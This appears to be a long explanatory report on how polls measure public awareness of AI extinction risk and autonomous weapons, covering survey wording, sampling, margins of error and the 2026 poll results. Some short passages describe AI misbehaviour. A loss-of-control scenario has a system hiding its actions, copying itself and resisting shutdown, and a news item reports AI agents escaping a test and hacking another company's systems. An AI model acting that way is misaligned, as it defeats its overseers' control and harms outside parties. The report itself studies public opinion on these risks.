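# What the Public Knows about Long-Term AI Risks and Autonomous Weapons, and How Education and Technical Enthusiasm Affect It

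## What surveys mean by awareness of AI risk

Polling firms, universities and governments ask people what they know, expect and fear about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do things such as write text, recognise faces or steer vehicles. Many of the questions concern jobs or privacy. Others concern two things that few respondents have direct experience of: a possible catastrophe for humanity caused by future AI, and weapons that select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Published figures for public awareness of these two subjects differ widely, largely because pollsters and journalists use "awareness" to mean several different things.

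Campaign groups can use survey figures to make their case, and policymakers can use them to write rules that respond to public concerns, as Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In Geneva, a week of UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to work on a possible accord by 2028, but with no commitment to binding rules, as the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). How hard voters press their governments before then depends partly on whether they know what the talks are about. However, researchers still know little about how worry about AI affects votes, or how much it matters to voters compared with other political issues.

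### Long-term risks and everyday concerns

Long-term AI risk means possible large-scale harm from AI systems more capable than today's. One example is a future system so good at biology that a small group of people could use it to design and release a new epidemic disease.

In other scenarios the AI system itself is the problem. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. For example, a company might put a system in charge of its computer network, and the system might hide its actions from the staff, copy itself to machines elsewhere and keep running after they try to shut it down. For that to happen, the system must be able to evade oversight and carry out long plans,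 it must tend to use those abilities against its operators, and people must have given it enough access to do damage.

The tendency could come from a person who instructs a system to escape, or from training that went wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that nobody intended.

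Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans, for instance if a system beyond anyone's control spread a lethal pathogen across the world. It is the most extreme long-term risk. In a less extreme loss of control, humanity might survive but no longer decide its own affairs. Experts disagree sharply about extinction. Some find it plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A survey question about extinction therefore has no agreed correct answer. A respondent may know the debate well and still reject the danger, and a pollster who counts only believers as "aware" will wrongly classify that respondent as unaware.

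People also have everyday concerns about harms they can meet now or soon, such as job loss, scams, hacking, loss of privacy and false information. Bengio and colleagues describe criminals who use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and early signs of falling demand for junior workers in some occupations, such as writing. Some survey answers could refer to either kind of risk. A respondent who ticks "cyberattacks" on a list might be thinking of a stolen bank password, which is an everyday harm, or of an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a country's power supply, which is closer to catastrophe.

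### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Officials often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems" and campaigners often call them "killer robots"; this report uses both terms to mean the same thing. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that states have no agreed definition for use in international forums. The Pentagon's definition, in Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this test functional because it concerns the human's role rather than the machine's shape or sophistication. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so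 the American wording may change.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses a very similar definition and explains how the weapons work. According to its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure heat, shape, speed, weight or sound in the surroundings. When the readings match a "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon applies force. The user does not know exactly what it will strike, or exactly where and when. In the ICRC explainer *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Red Cross adviser Neil Davison says that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user.

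Landmines meet this definition, as do certain systems that shoot down incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which are flying explosives that circle an area until they find a target. None of these needs AI, but newer weapons may use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets even when its radio link is cut.

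A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a human operator watches the camera feed, picks the target and fires. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone does not become an autonomous weapon just by steering itself along a route or locking on to a target that a human has already picked. Software that only recommends targets, such as buildings it finds in satellite images, also falls outside the definition, because an officer decides whether to attack. When these technologies use AI, they belong to the wider category of military AI.

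Ordinary respondents are unlikely to draw these distinctions. Someone who has seen news footage of piloted drones may sincerely say they have heard of autonomous weapons, while someone else may picture a humanoid robot from a film. In a 2019 British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, cited by Dreksler and colleagues, a quarter of the people asked to define AI in their own words thought it simply meant robots.

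### Five meanings of awareness

Take an invented respondent, Ruth, who answers a telephone survey about AI and human extinction. Her answers to five questions appear below.

| What the pollster measures | Question | Ruth's answer | Aware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the risk unprompted | What, if anything, could wipe out humanity? | Nuclear war, or the climate | No |
| Recognising it | Have you heard that some scientists think AI could? | Yes, on the radio | Yes |
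| Finding it likely | How likely is that in the next 50 years? | Very unlikely | No |
| Worrying about it | How worried are you that AI could cause human extinction? | Fairly worried | Yes |
| Ranking it high | Which three of these nine AI risks matter most? | Jobs, scams, false news | No |

Ruth's answers are consistent. She has heard of the danger, doubts that it will happen, dislikes the thought of it and has more pressing concerns. But a news story could report a frightened public if it used only her fourth answer, or an indifferent one if it used only her fifth. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 poll that asked a question of the fourth type. Half of its sample of about a thousand registered American voters were very or extremely concerned about AI causing extinction. That figure doesn't show how many would have raised the subject themselves.

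The distinction between the first and fourth rows comes up often in this field, so it needs fixed names. Unprompted awareness means naming a risk in reply to a question that does not mention it. Prompted concern means expressing worry after the interviewer has named the risk. Priority means how high people place a risk when they must rank it against other problems, or whether they pick it when they must choose among them.

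Worry is the hardest of the five to interpret. Dreksler and colleagues point out that questions about concern seldom make clear what respondents should consider. One person may report how bad the event would be, another may also take into account how unlikely she thinks it is, and the published percentage combines their answers. It is also usually unclear whether people fear for themselves or for society. Recognition has a different weakness, because people can easily claim to have heard of something when they haven't. The polling firm Ipsos regularly adds a made-up politician to its lists, and in 2022 about 6 per cent of respondents claimed to know "a great deal" about this person and another 6 per cent "a fair amount".

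Researchers have not settled on a common vocabulary either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, although the words mean different things. A person may accept AI, meaning they are willing to use it, while holding a low opinion of it.

### The research behind the figures

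More than half of the studies that Biały and colleagues collected date from 2023 or 2024, and nearly 60 per cent rely on surveys. They note with some surprise that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks, hardly appears in the empirical studies. Most arguments about long-term risk concern systems of about that level or beyond, so the scholarly literature has little evidence of public attitudes toward the systems most relevant to long-term risk.

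Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, gathered from English-language sources published between 2014 and 2023. In its public surveys, 88 per cent of the questions concern what respondents know or think, 4 per cent concern emotions and 7 per cent concern behaviour. The 88 per cent mixes knowledge with opinion, which is unhelpful for a study of awareness, but opinion clearly predominates, since few surveys test what people know. Most rely on respondents' own estimate of their knowledge, and many assume that respondents are already familiar with AI. Only 11 per cent of the questions offer a "don't know" option, so a person with no view often has to invent one.

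The paper describes the field as fragmented. Academics, polling companies, think tanks and governments all run surveys, but they use different wordings, time frames and lists of risks, and seldom repeat one another's questions. Few surveys put the same question to new samples year after year. Germany had a monthly one between 2020 and 2024, with a thousand respondents each time, but the paper reports no known equivalent in the United States at the time of writing. About three quarters of the questions in the database went only to people in the Global North, so "the public" in this literature often means Americans, Britons or other Europeans.

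### How to read a poll

Survey questions about AI risk can be open, so that respondents answer in their own words, or closed, with fixed answers to choose from. Kieslich and colleagues asked almost 15,000 adults in Germany an open question about which issues related to AI had concerned them most in recent times, and accepted "none" as a reply. A 2023 British government survey asked a closed question, letting respondents pick up to three risks from a list of nine. Open questions show what is already on people's minds, but somebody has to sort the replies into categories. Closed questions are quick to count, but they remind people of risks they would not have thought of. The list also affects the result, because a risk looks more or less important depending on which others are listed, and respondents cannot choose a risk that the pollster left out.

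Who answers matters just as much. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the whole population, so everyone has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. Pollsters can correct a panel by weighting. If graduates make up 40 per cent of the panel but 30 per cent of the population, each graduate's answer counts as three quarters of an answer. But weighting corrects only for traits the pollster has measured. People who volunteer for online surveys are probably more at ease with technology than their neighbours of the same age and schooling, which is a problem for research on technology. Of the studies for which the database records the sampling method, 18 per cent used probability samples and 43 per cent recruited people online with no quotas or weights.

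Panels also attract careless or dishonest respondents. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 4 to 7 per cent of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus answers, which tended to be positive. These answers hardly matter when a majority holds an opinion, but if 8 per cent of a panel says it expects human extinction within ten years, and 5 per cent would agree to nearly anything, the finding is close to worthless.

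The margin of error measures how far chance alone may have moved a result. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, it is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a thousand respondents and a share of 50 per cent, this is about 3 percentage points either way. If a pollster drew many such samples and marked out that range around each result, about 95 per cent of the ranges would contain the true figure. The formula assumes random selection, so reporting a margin of error for an opt-in panel makes the result look more precise than the method can support. The margin also never covers errors from badly worded questions.

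Sampling error is larger when a survey compares groups, such as graduates and everyone else, because each group is smaller than the full sample. If a random sample of 1,000 people includes 300 graduates, the margin of error is nearly 6 points for the graduates alone and nearly 7 for the difference between them and the other 700. A 5-point gap in such a poll may be due to chance alone.

Even a reliable gap between graduates and non-graduates may have little to do with education. Suppose 40 per cent of younger adults and 60 per cent of older adults in a country worry about AI, whatever their schooling. If 70 per cent of graduates are young but only 40 per cent of non-graduates are, then 46 per cent of graduates will worry and 52 per cent of non-graduates. This 6-point gap comes entirely from age, and it vanishes when graduates are compared with non-graduates of the same age group. Researchers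 use statistical models to make that kind of comparison for many traits at once. The link that remains after they hold the other measured differences constant is called the adjusted association. It can still mislead, because researchers cannot adjust for traits they did not measure. For example, people who enjoy science may be more likely both to go to university and to follow news about AI. If the questionnaire does not cover that interest, the estimate for having a degree will include its effect.

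## How many people name AI as a threat to humanity unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory campaigns to make the public aware of threats to humanity's survival. Five times since late 2022, it has asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. The question doesn't mention AI. The Observatory counts respondents as aware if they list AI or something similar, such as "robots" or "computers", but "technology" doesn't count. It recruits respondents, American adults who speak fluent English, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

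In December 2022, 7 per cent of respondents named AI as a threat to humanity without being prompted. By about August 2026, 34 per cent did. The series is small and rough, but few surveys repeat their questions, so there is little to compare it with.

| Wave | Named AI | Margin of error (points) | Change since previous wave (points) | Margin on the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | | |
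| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | +9 | ±6.3 |
| About August 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | +10 | ±7.2 |

### What chance can explain

The margins in the table assume 300 people in each wave. For the latest wave, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66/300), or about 5 points, so the range is 29 to 39 per cent. A change between two waves has a wider margin because chance affects both figures: 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/300 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/300). For the rise from 24 to 34 per cent, this is about 7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 10-point rise. The 3-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024 is well within its margin, so awareness may not have changed that year. The first change, which followed the release of ChatGPT, only just exceeds its margin.

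The actual survey waves differed in size and makeup. The first wave consisted of ten batches of 50 and included both Dutch and American respondents. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed 350 people in seven batches of 50. Using 350 in the formula reduces the April 2023 margin of error from 3.7 to 3.4 points and doesn't change any of these conclusions.

The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as it did after ChatGPT appeared. The raw figures are consistent with this, since awareness has risen about 1.25 points a month since December 2025, compared with 0.45 a month over the twenty months before. However, both rates depend on the December 2025 figure. If that figure was a few points too low by chance, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast. The difference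 between the two rates is 0.8 points a month, with a margin of error of about 1.1, so the acceleration could be due to sampling error, although the rise itself is not.

### Who answers on Prolific

These calculations treat the respondents as a random sample of Prolific's users, who are not representative of the country. When the Existential Risk Observatory published its first results, a reader warned that Prolific's American users, before any weighting, are quite liberal and educated, and that 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Nationally, Biden won about 52 per cent of the votes cast for the two men in 2020.

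The sample's political tilt probably has only a small effect on the total. If Biden voters and Trump voters differed by ten points in how often they name AI, correcting the mix of voters would move the total by only about 2 points. Education may not matter much either. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), a survey for the think tank Rethink Priorities, found no clear link between a person's education and naming AI as a cause of extinction.

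Familiarity with technology is a more likely source of bias. In the April 2023 wave, at least 80 per cent of every batch said they knew of ChatGPT. Three months later, 27 per cent of American adults had still heard nothing at all about it, according to trend figures from Pew Research Center's randomly recruited panel (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). The gap isn't large, and the questions differed, but it suggests that Prolific's users hear about AI sooner than the general public.

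Two estimates for Britain in 2024 differ widely, which gives some idea of how much the method can matter. Elsey and Moss also used Prolific and asked for three likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, but they had 1,452 respondents and weighted them by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. They estimated in the summer of 2024 that 9 per cent of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first at 58 per cent, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 42, pandemics at 37 and cosmic events such as asteroids at 25. The Observatory's figure for Britain in its 2024 wave was 19 per cent, according to *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI.

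The two surveys covered the same country on the same platform in the same year, yet their results differ by a factor of two. The weights may explain some of the gap, and so may the wording, since the Observatory asks what "could potentially" cause extinction and Elsey and Moss asked what was most likely to. Nobody has separated these effects or put the question to a probability sample, so the US figure could be well below 34 per cent.

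### Careless and machine-written answers

The Observatory acknowledges that some participants don't take its questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other, so it doesn't consider the 34 per cent very meaningful by itself. Careless answers distort the results less here than in a tick-box poll, though, where a bored respondent can say yes to everything. With an open question, that respondent still has to type something and has no particular reason to type "AI". Elsey and Moss discarded only five people for nonsense or empty answers.

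If respondents paste the question into a chatbot, it may well list AI among the causes of extinction. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried to find out how common this is. In a survey about drones in the summer of 2025, they recorded copying, pasting and keystrokes, and flagged people who had copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere. On Prolific they flagged 8 per cent of respondents to the basic version, 2 per cent in a longer version and none when the instructions asked people not to use AI. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the share was 84 per cent. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other respondents.

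In the worst case, where 8 per cent of the Observatory's latest respondents used a chatbot and all of their answers mentioned AI, about 28 per cent of the other respondents would have named AI ((34 − 8)/92). That would still be four times the figure for December 2022, when ChatGPT was only days or weeks old. But the 8 per cent estimate comes from four people out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 19 per cent. If it were 19 per cent, the same calculation would give about 19 per cent, which is much closer to the 2024 figure. Xu and Malkin also cite other researchers who put chatbot use higher, including one team that estimated chatbots wrote about 30 per cent of open answers in paid online surveys.

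### What counts as naming AI

The coding rule is simple enough to apply by hand, but it wrongly counts some answers as mentions of AI and misses others. The invented answers below show both errors, with Elsey and Moss's rule for comparison. Their AI category covers robots, AI and artificial intelligence, and they put vaguer mentions of technology in a separate category.

| Answer | Existential Risk Observatory | Elsey and Moss | What the respondent might mean |
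|---|---|---|---|
| "Robots take over" | Aware | AI | A film, or a real loss of control |
| "Technology" | Not aware | General technology | AI, gene editing, or smartphones |
| "Nuclear war started by a computer" | Aware, because "computer" counts | Probably nuclear weapons | A false alarm in a warning system, or an AI with launch authority |
| "A man-made virus" | Not aware | Man-made pandemic | A laboratory leak, or a terrorist whom a chatbot helped |

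The rule counts a respondent who remembers a film but misses one who fears a chatbot-assisted epidemic, a long-term AI risk that experts take seriously. Robots are probably a smaller part of the problem than they were. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction.

The Observatory has used the same rule throughout, so the rule alone can't explain the rise, but a change in vocabulary could explain part of it. According to Pew, the share of Americans who say they have heard a lot about AI rose from 26 per cent in December 2022 to 48 per cent in February 2026. Someone with a vague fear of machines might have written "technology" in the first wave and "AI" in the last, and so been counted as unaware and then as aware without thinking any differently about extinction.

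The limit of three answers can also hide awareness of AI risk, because a person may know the argument about AI but consider three other dangers more likely. Readers raised this problem when the Existential Risk Observatory published *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). The author replied that it would hardly matter, because few people have three other serious worries about extinction. But about nine in ten of Elsey and Moss's British respondents gave answers in three separate categories, and most answers concerned war, the climate or disease. Elsey and Moss suspect that the limit explains why supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK were, surprisingly, the most likely to name AI. Reform voters mentioned climate change much less, which left them room for another answer. By the same logic, the American figure could rise a little as memories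 of Covid fade and fewer people list pandemics.

The question therefore measures priority as well as awareness. When the polling firm YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes in 2023, 17 per cent picked AI or robots, nearly twice the share that Elsey and Moss found without a list. Elsey and Moss guess that some people never think of AI until they see it written down, and that others think of it but fear looking silly.

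The Observatory also has a stake in the answer. It has called it "imperative" to educate the public about the potential risks of AI, and its headline presented a result from about 300 paid panellists as 24 per cent of "the US public". It once described a rise from 6.9 to 12.3 per cent as growth of 178 per cent rather than 78. These presentation errors do not affect the counts. A US survey by an independent team asking the same question would settle more than further argument about motives.

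### Open questions that start from AI

Other researchers have instead named AI and asked what comes to mind. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović, 2022) is the largest such study, with almost 15,000 respondents in Germany, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It combined fifteen surveys that the polling institute forsa ran between May 2020 and April 2021. Forsa drew the samples at random from an online panel recruited by telephone. Respondents could write down up to three issues.

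Fifty-one per cent of respondents said that no AI issue had concerned them recently. Another 2 per cent didn't know the term artificial intelligence and 5 per cent preferred not to answer, which left 41.5 per cent who named an issue. Self-driving cars and other forms of mobility came up most often, with 2,087 mentions, followed by medicine with 997. The codebook has no category for extinction. Whether humans can control AI came up 262 times among 14,988 people (under 2 per cent), and military uses came up 98 times.

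The German respondents answered before ChatGPT was released, and many were probably thinking about what interested them as much as what they feared, which would explain the mentions of self-driving cars. The coding also lost information because each answer received only one code. Kieslich and colleagues warn that people who don't mention an issue may still be aware of it, and that the method captures only what is on people's personal agenda.

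American polls from 2025 and 2026 use the same approach with a public that knows much more about AI, and respondents still rarely mention extinction. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a probability sample of 5,023 adults, 57 per cent rated the risks of AI for society as high. Pew then asked those people to give their main reason in their own words. The most common reply, from 27 per cent of them, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, while 18 per cent mentioned false information and 17 per cent mentioned people's ability to control AI. That last group is roughly 10 per cent of all adults (0.57 × 0.17), and not all of them had runaway machines in mind. One man Pew quotes in this group worried that society would be too slow to regulate.

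For *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,741 voters in February 2026 how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. About one in five of those who answered raised job loss or the concentration of wealth. The next most common themes were false information, the decline of human skills, and the water and power that data centres use. Because the question covered only five years, it gave people little reason to mention the end of humanity. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults saying how they felt about AI, with no time limit on the future they could discuss. They mostly talked about weak regulation, lost jobs and false information. A few people remarked that even the builders of AI didn't seem to be in control of it.

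These results are compatible with the Observatory's. When pollsters ask about AI in general, people think of whichever harm feels nearest, such as losing their job, and for most people that is not extinction. They may still think of AI when asked about extinction.

### What a one-word answer reveals

However the question is asked, the typical answer is a word or two. A respondent who lists "AI" as a cause of extinction has connected the two without prompting, but the count doesn't distinguish someone who has read about systems that evade their operators from someone who saw a headline the day before. The Observatory links the latest jump to faster progress in AI and to heavy media coverage during what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026. If that is right, some of the increase may fade as coverage declines, but only later surveys can show this.

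The answer also doesn't show how likely the respondent thinks the event is. When the Observatory also asked for probabilities, many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they had not seen AI as a threat at all. In its first wave, before participants saw the news items it was testing, they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5 per cent on average. Only 7 per cent of the Americans and 11 per cent of the Dutch had just named AI as a possible cause.

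## How many people worry when the threat is named

Between 13 September and 13 October 2026, three polls asked Americans directly about AI ending humanity. The share of the public that saw or feared the danger was 17, 33, 63 or 73 per cent, depending on the poll and the answers counted. All four figures are accurate. They differ because one pollster asked how people felt while the other two asked how large the risk was, and because journalists counted different answers as a yes.

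### Three questions about human survival

In an online poll for the news organisation Politico from 13 to 15 September, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults to rate the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent called this almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The other 37 per cent saw a very low risk or none, or had no opinion. Politico added up the top three answers to get 63 per cent. Some outlets reported these risk ratings as fear, as in the Common Dreams headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

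Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did ask about emotion. The Connecticut university surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September and asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Seventy-three per cent were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent), while 14 per cent were not so concerned and 11 per cent were not concerned at all.

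ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October about several possible consequences of the growth of AI. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which reproduces ABC's report, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, the smallest share for any danger listed.

| Poll | How it found respondents | What they rated | Strongest answers | Adding the middle answer |
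|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | Online | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% "almost certain" or "significant" | 63% with "moderate" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Random telephone calls | Concern that AI could threaten survival | 38% "very concerned" | 73% with "somewhat concerned" |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos | Randomly recruited panel | Risk of extinction | 33% "high risk" | |

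The polls agree much more closely on the strongest answers than on the headline totals. Three firms that recruited respondents in different ways each found that roughly a third of the public gave the strongest answer. The gap between Quinnipiac's 38 per cent and ABC's 33 is only slightly wider than chance would produce. The larger gap, 63 against 73 per cent, appears when the milder answers are added.

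The margins of error are not equally trustworthy. Public First's 2.2 points is what the standard formula gives for 2,064 randomly chosen people, so it doesn't account for weighting. For Quinnipiac's 1,202 interviews the formula gives 2.8 points, but the reported margin is 3.5. Quinnipiac University Poll includes a "design effect" in its margins, which is the extra uncertainty from counting some respondents more heavily than others. This makes its interviews about as informative as 780 from a random sample.

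### How one public can give all four answers

Take an invented group of 100 Americans who answer all three questions.

| People | Public First | ABC, Post and Ipsos | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Almost certain | High risk | Very concerned |
| 16 | Significant risk | High risk | Very concerned |
| 4 | Significant risk | Less than high | Very concerned |
| 26 | Moderate risk | Less than high | Somewhat concerned |
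| 10 | Very low risk or none | Less than high | Somewhat concerned |
| 27 | Very low risk, none or no opinion | Less than high or no opinion | Not concerned or no opinion |

This group matches the 17, 33, 63 and 73 per cent figures exactly, and it comes within a percentage point of Quinnipiac's split between the very and the somewhat concerned. Real people do not answer so neatly, and nobody has put all three questions to the same sample, so the table shows only that the results are compatible.

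Like the invented Ruth, ten people in the group think the risk is very low or absent but are still somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's question was also easy to agree with, because it hedged twice by asking about systems that "could potentially" threaten survival. A threat to survival is also a weaker idea than the destruction of humanity, since nuclear weapons have threatened human survival for decades without ending it.

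The word "moderate" is also a problem, because it has no number attached. One respondent might use it for a chance of one in fifty and another for one in three. It is also the middle of Public First's scale, where people without a firm view tend to settle. More people chose it than either of the stronger answers, and counting it raises the headline figure from 37 to 63 per cent.

The 17 per cent who think destruction almost certain may be less gloomy than their answer suggests. The question set no time limit, so a person who expects the end in a thousand years could have chosen that answer. Some may not have meant it. If 4 to 7 per cent of Public First's sample gave bogus answers, as in the opt-in polls that Pew checked, and all of them chose "almost certain", the share among genuine respondents would be 11 to 14 per cent.

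Polls before 2026 found the same gap between concern and belief. In Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database that groups similar questions, agreement averaged 54 per cent across three questions about concern over AI extinction and 28 per cent across five about whether the risk is real. The groups of questions are small and do not cover the same countries, so the difference is a rough guide to the effect of wording.

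YouGov, which surveys members of its own opt-in panel, found an even wider gap between two polls. In August 2025, it asked 1,128 US citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent, and 16 per cent picked robots or AI, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reported that in YouGov's October survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

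These two results are hard to reconcile if "likely" means a better than even chance. Humanity can die out only once, so anyone who gave AI that chance of destroying it would have to name AI as the most likely cause, but only 16 per cent put AI in their top three. Sampling differences cannot explain a gap of 37 points, so much of the October majority must have used "somewhat likely" to mean something closer to "I can imagine it".

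### The news in September 2026

All three autumn polls followed a run of alarming news. Over the summer OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company's systems. In September a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, publicly resigned because he feared AI might wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

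Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote in favour of slowing development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed with him, as Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported. On 15 September, the last day of Public First's survey, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, headlined a forum in Washington on the dangers of AI. Trump called the warnings a "hoax". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

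Without results for the same questions from July, before the warnings, the nearest comparison is a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. In that poll, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). ABC's October figure of 33 per cent is higher, but ABC asked about "high risk" rather than what was "likely", and it surveyed all adults rather than registered voters.

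Some broader questions had been asked before in the same words, and the answers barely changed. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who see AI as having a negative impact on society went from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, which is within sampling error if the two samples were of similar size. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. General hostility to AI was therefore high before the September warnings. Fear of extinction could still have risen while general hostility stayed level.

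Comparisons with 2023 are weaker still. In May of that year, 61 per cent of respondents to another Reuters/Ipsos poll agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22 per cent disagreed and 17 per cent were unsure, according to GDN Online, a Bahraini news site. The 61 per cent is close to Politico's 63 per cent, but respondents could have agreed while thinking only of unemployment. In the Existential Risk Observatory's series, the share naming AI unprompted nearly tripled between April 2023 and August 2026. Prompted worry may have been widespread throughout that period while people became more likely to name AI without prompting, but no prompted series with constant wording is available here to confirm this.

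Identical percentages can also mislead when they come from different questions. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of respondents worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 73 per cent think safe development matters more than staying ahead of other countries. Neither question mentions human survival.

### People using AI, or AI acting by itself

The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. Fifty-two per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Two per cent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12 per cent had no opinion.

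Respondents had to choose between the two dangers, so the 33 per cent leaves out anyone who fears that AI will act on its own but fears misuse slightly more. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others. Since both groups are majorities, some people must hold both fears. "Harm" is much broader than extinction, though, and would include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

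The split matters for the questions about human survival because Public First asked respondents to rate the risk that AI will destroy humanity without saying how it would happen. Some may have pictured a system that escapes its operators, and others a terrorist with an engineered virus or a government that wages war with AI. The 63 per cent therefore cannot be read as fear of runaway machines alone. If Public First's respondents resembled Quinnipiac's, more of them were thinking of misuse by people than of runaway machines.

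People still care about human control of AI when a pollster raises it. In an autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About as many said the same of protecting the workforce. Neither question involved a trade-off, and few people have a reason to call human control unimportant.

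### Other countries

Public First put the same questions to more than two thousand people in each of Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. In each of these countries and the United States, between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, according to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax (2026). Between 22 and 33 per cent saw a very low risk or none. The share who saw at least a moderate risk was highest, at close to two-thirds, in the United States, France, Britain and Canada, according to *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24.

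The American total is high because more Americans chose the gravest answer. Seventeen per cent thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12 per cent across the six countries, which implies an average of about 11 per cent for the other five. Moderate answers were no more common in the United States than elsewhere, at about 26 per cent.

Surveys of attitudes to AI in general usually show a difference between English-speaking countries and continental Europe. YouGov found people in English-speaking countries more negative than western Europeans. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) draws on a nine-country survey in which 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35 per cent in continental Europe.

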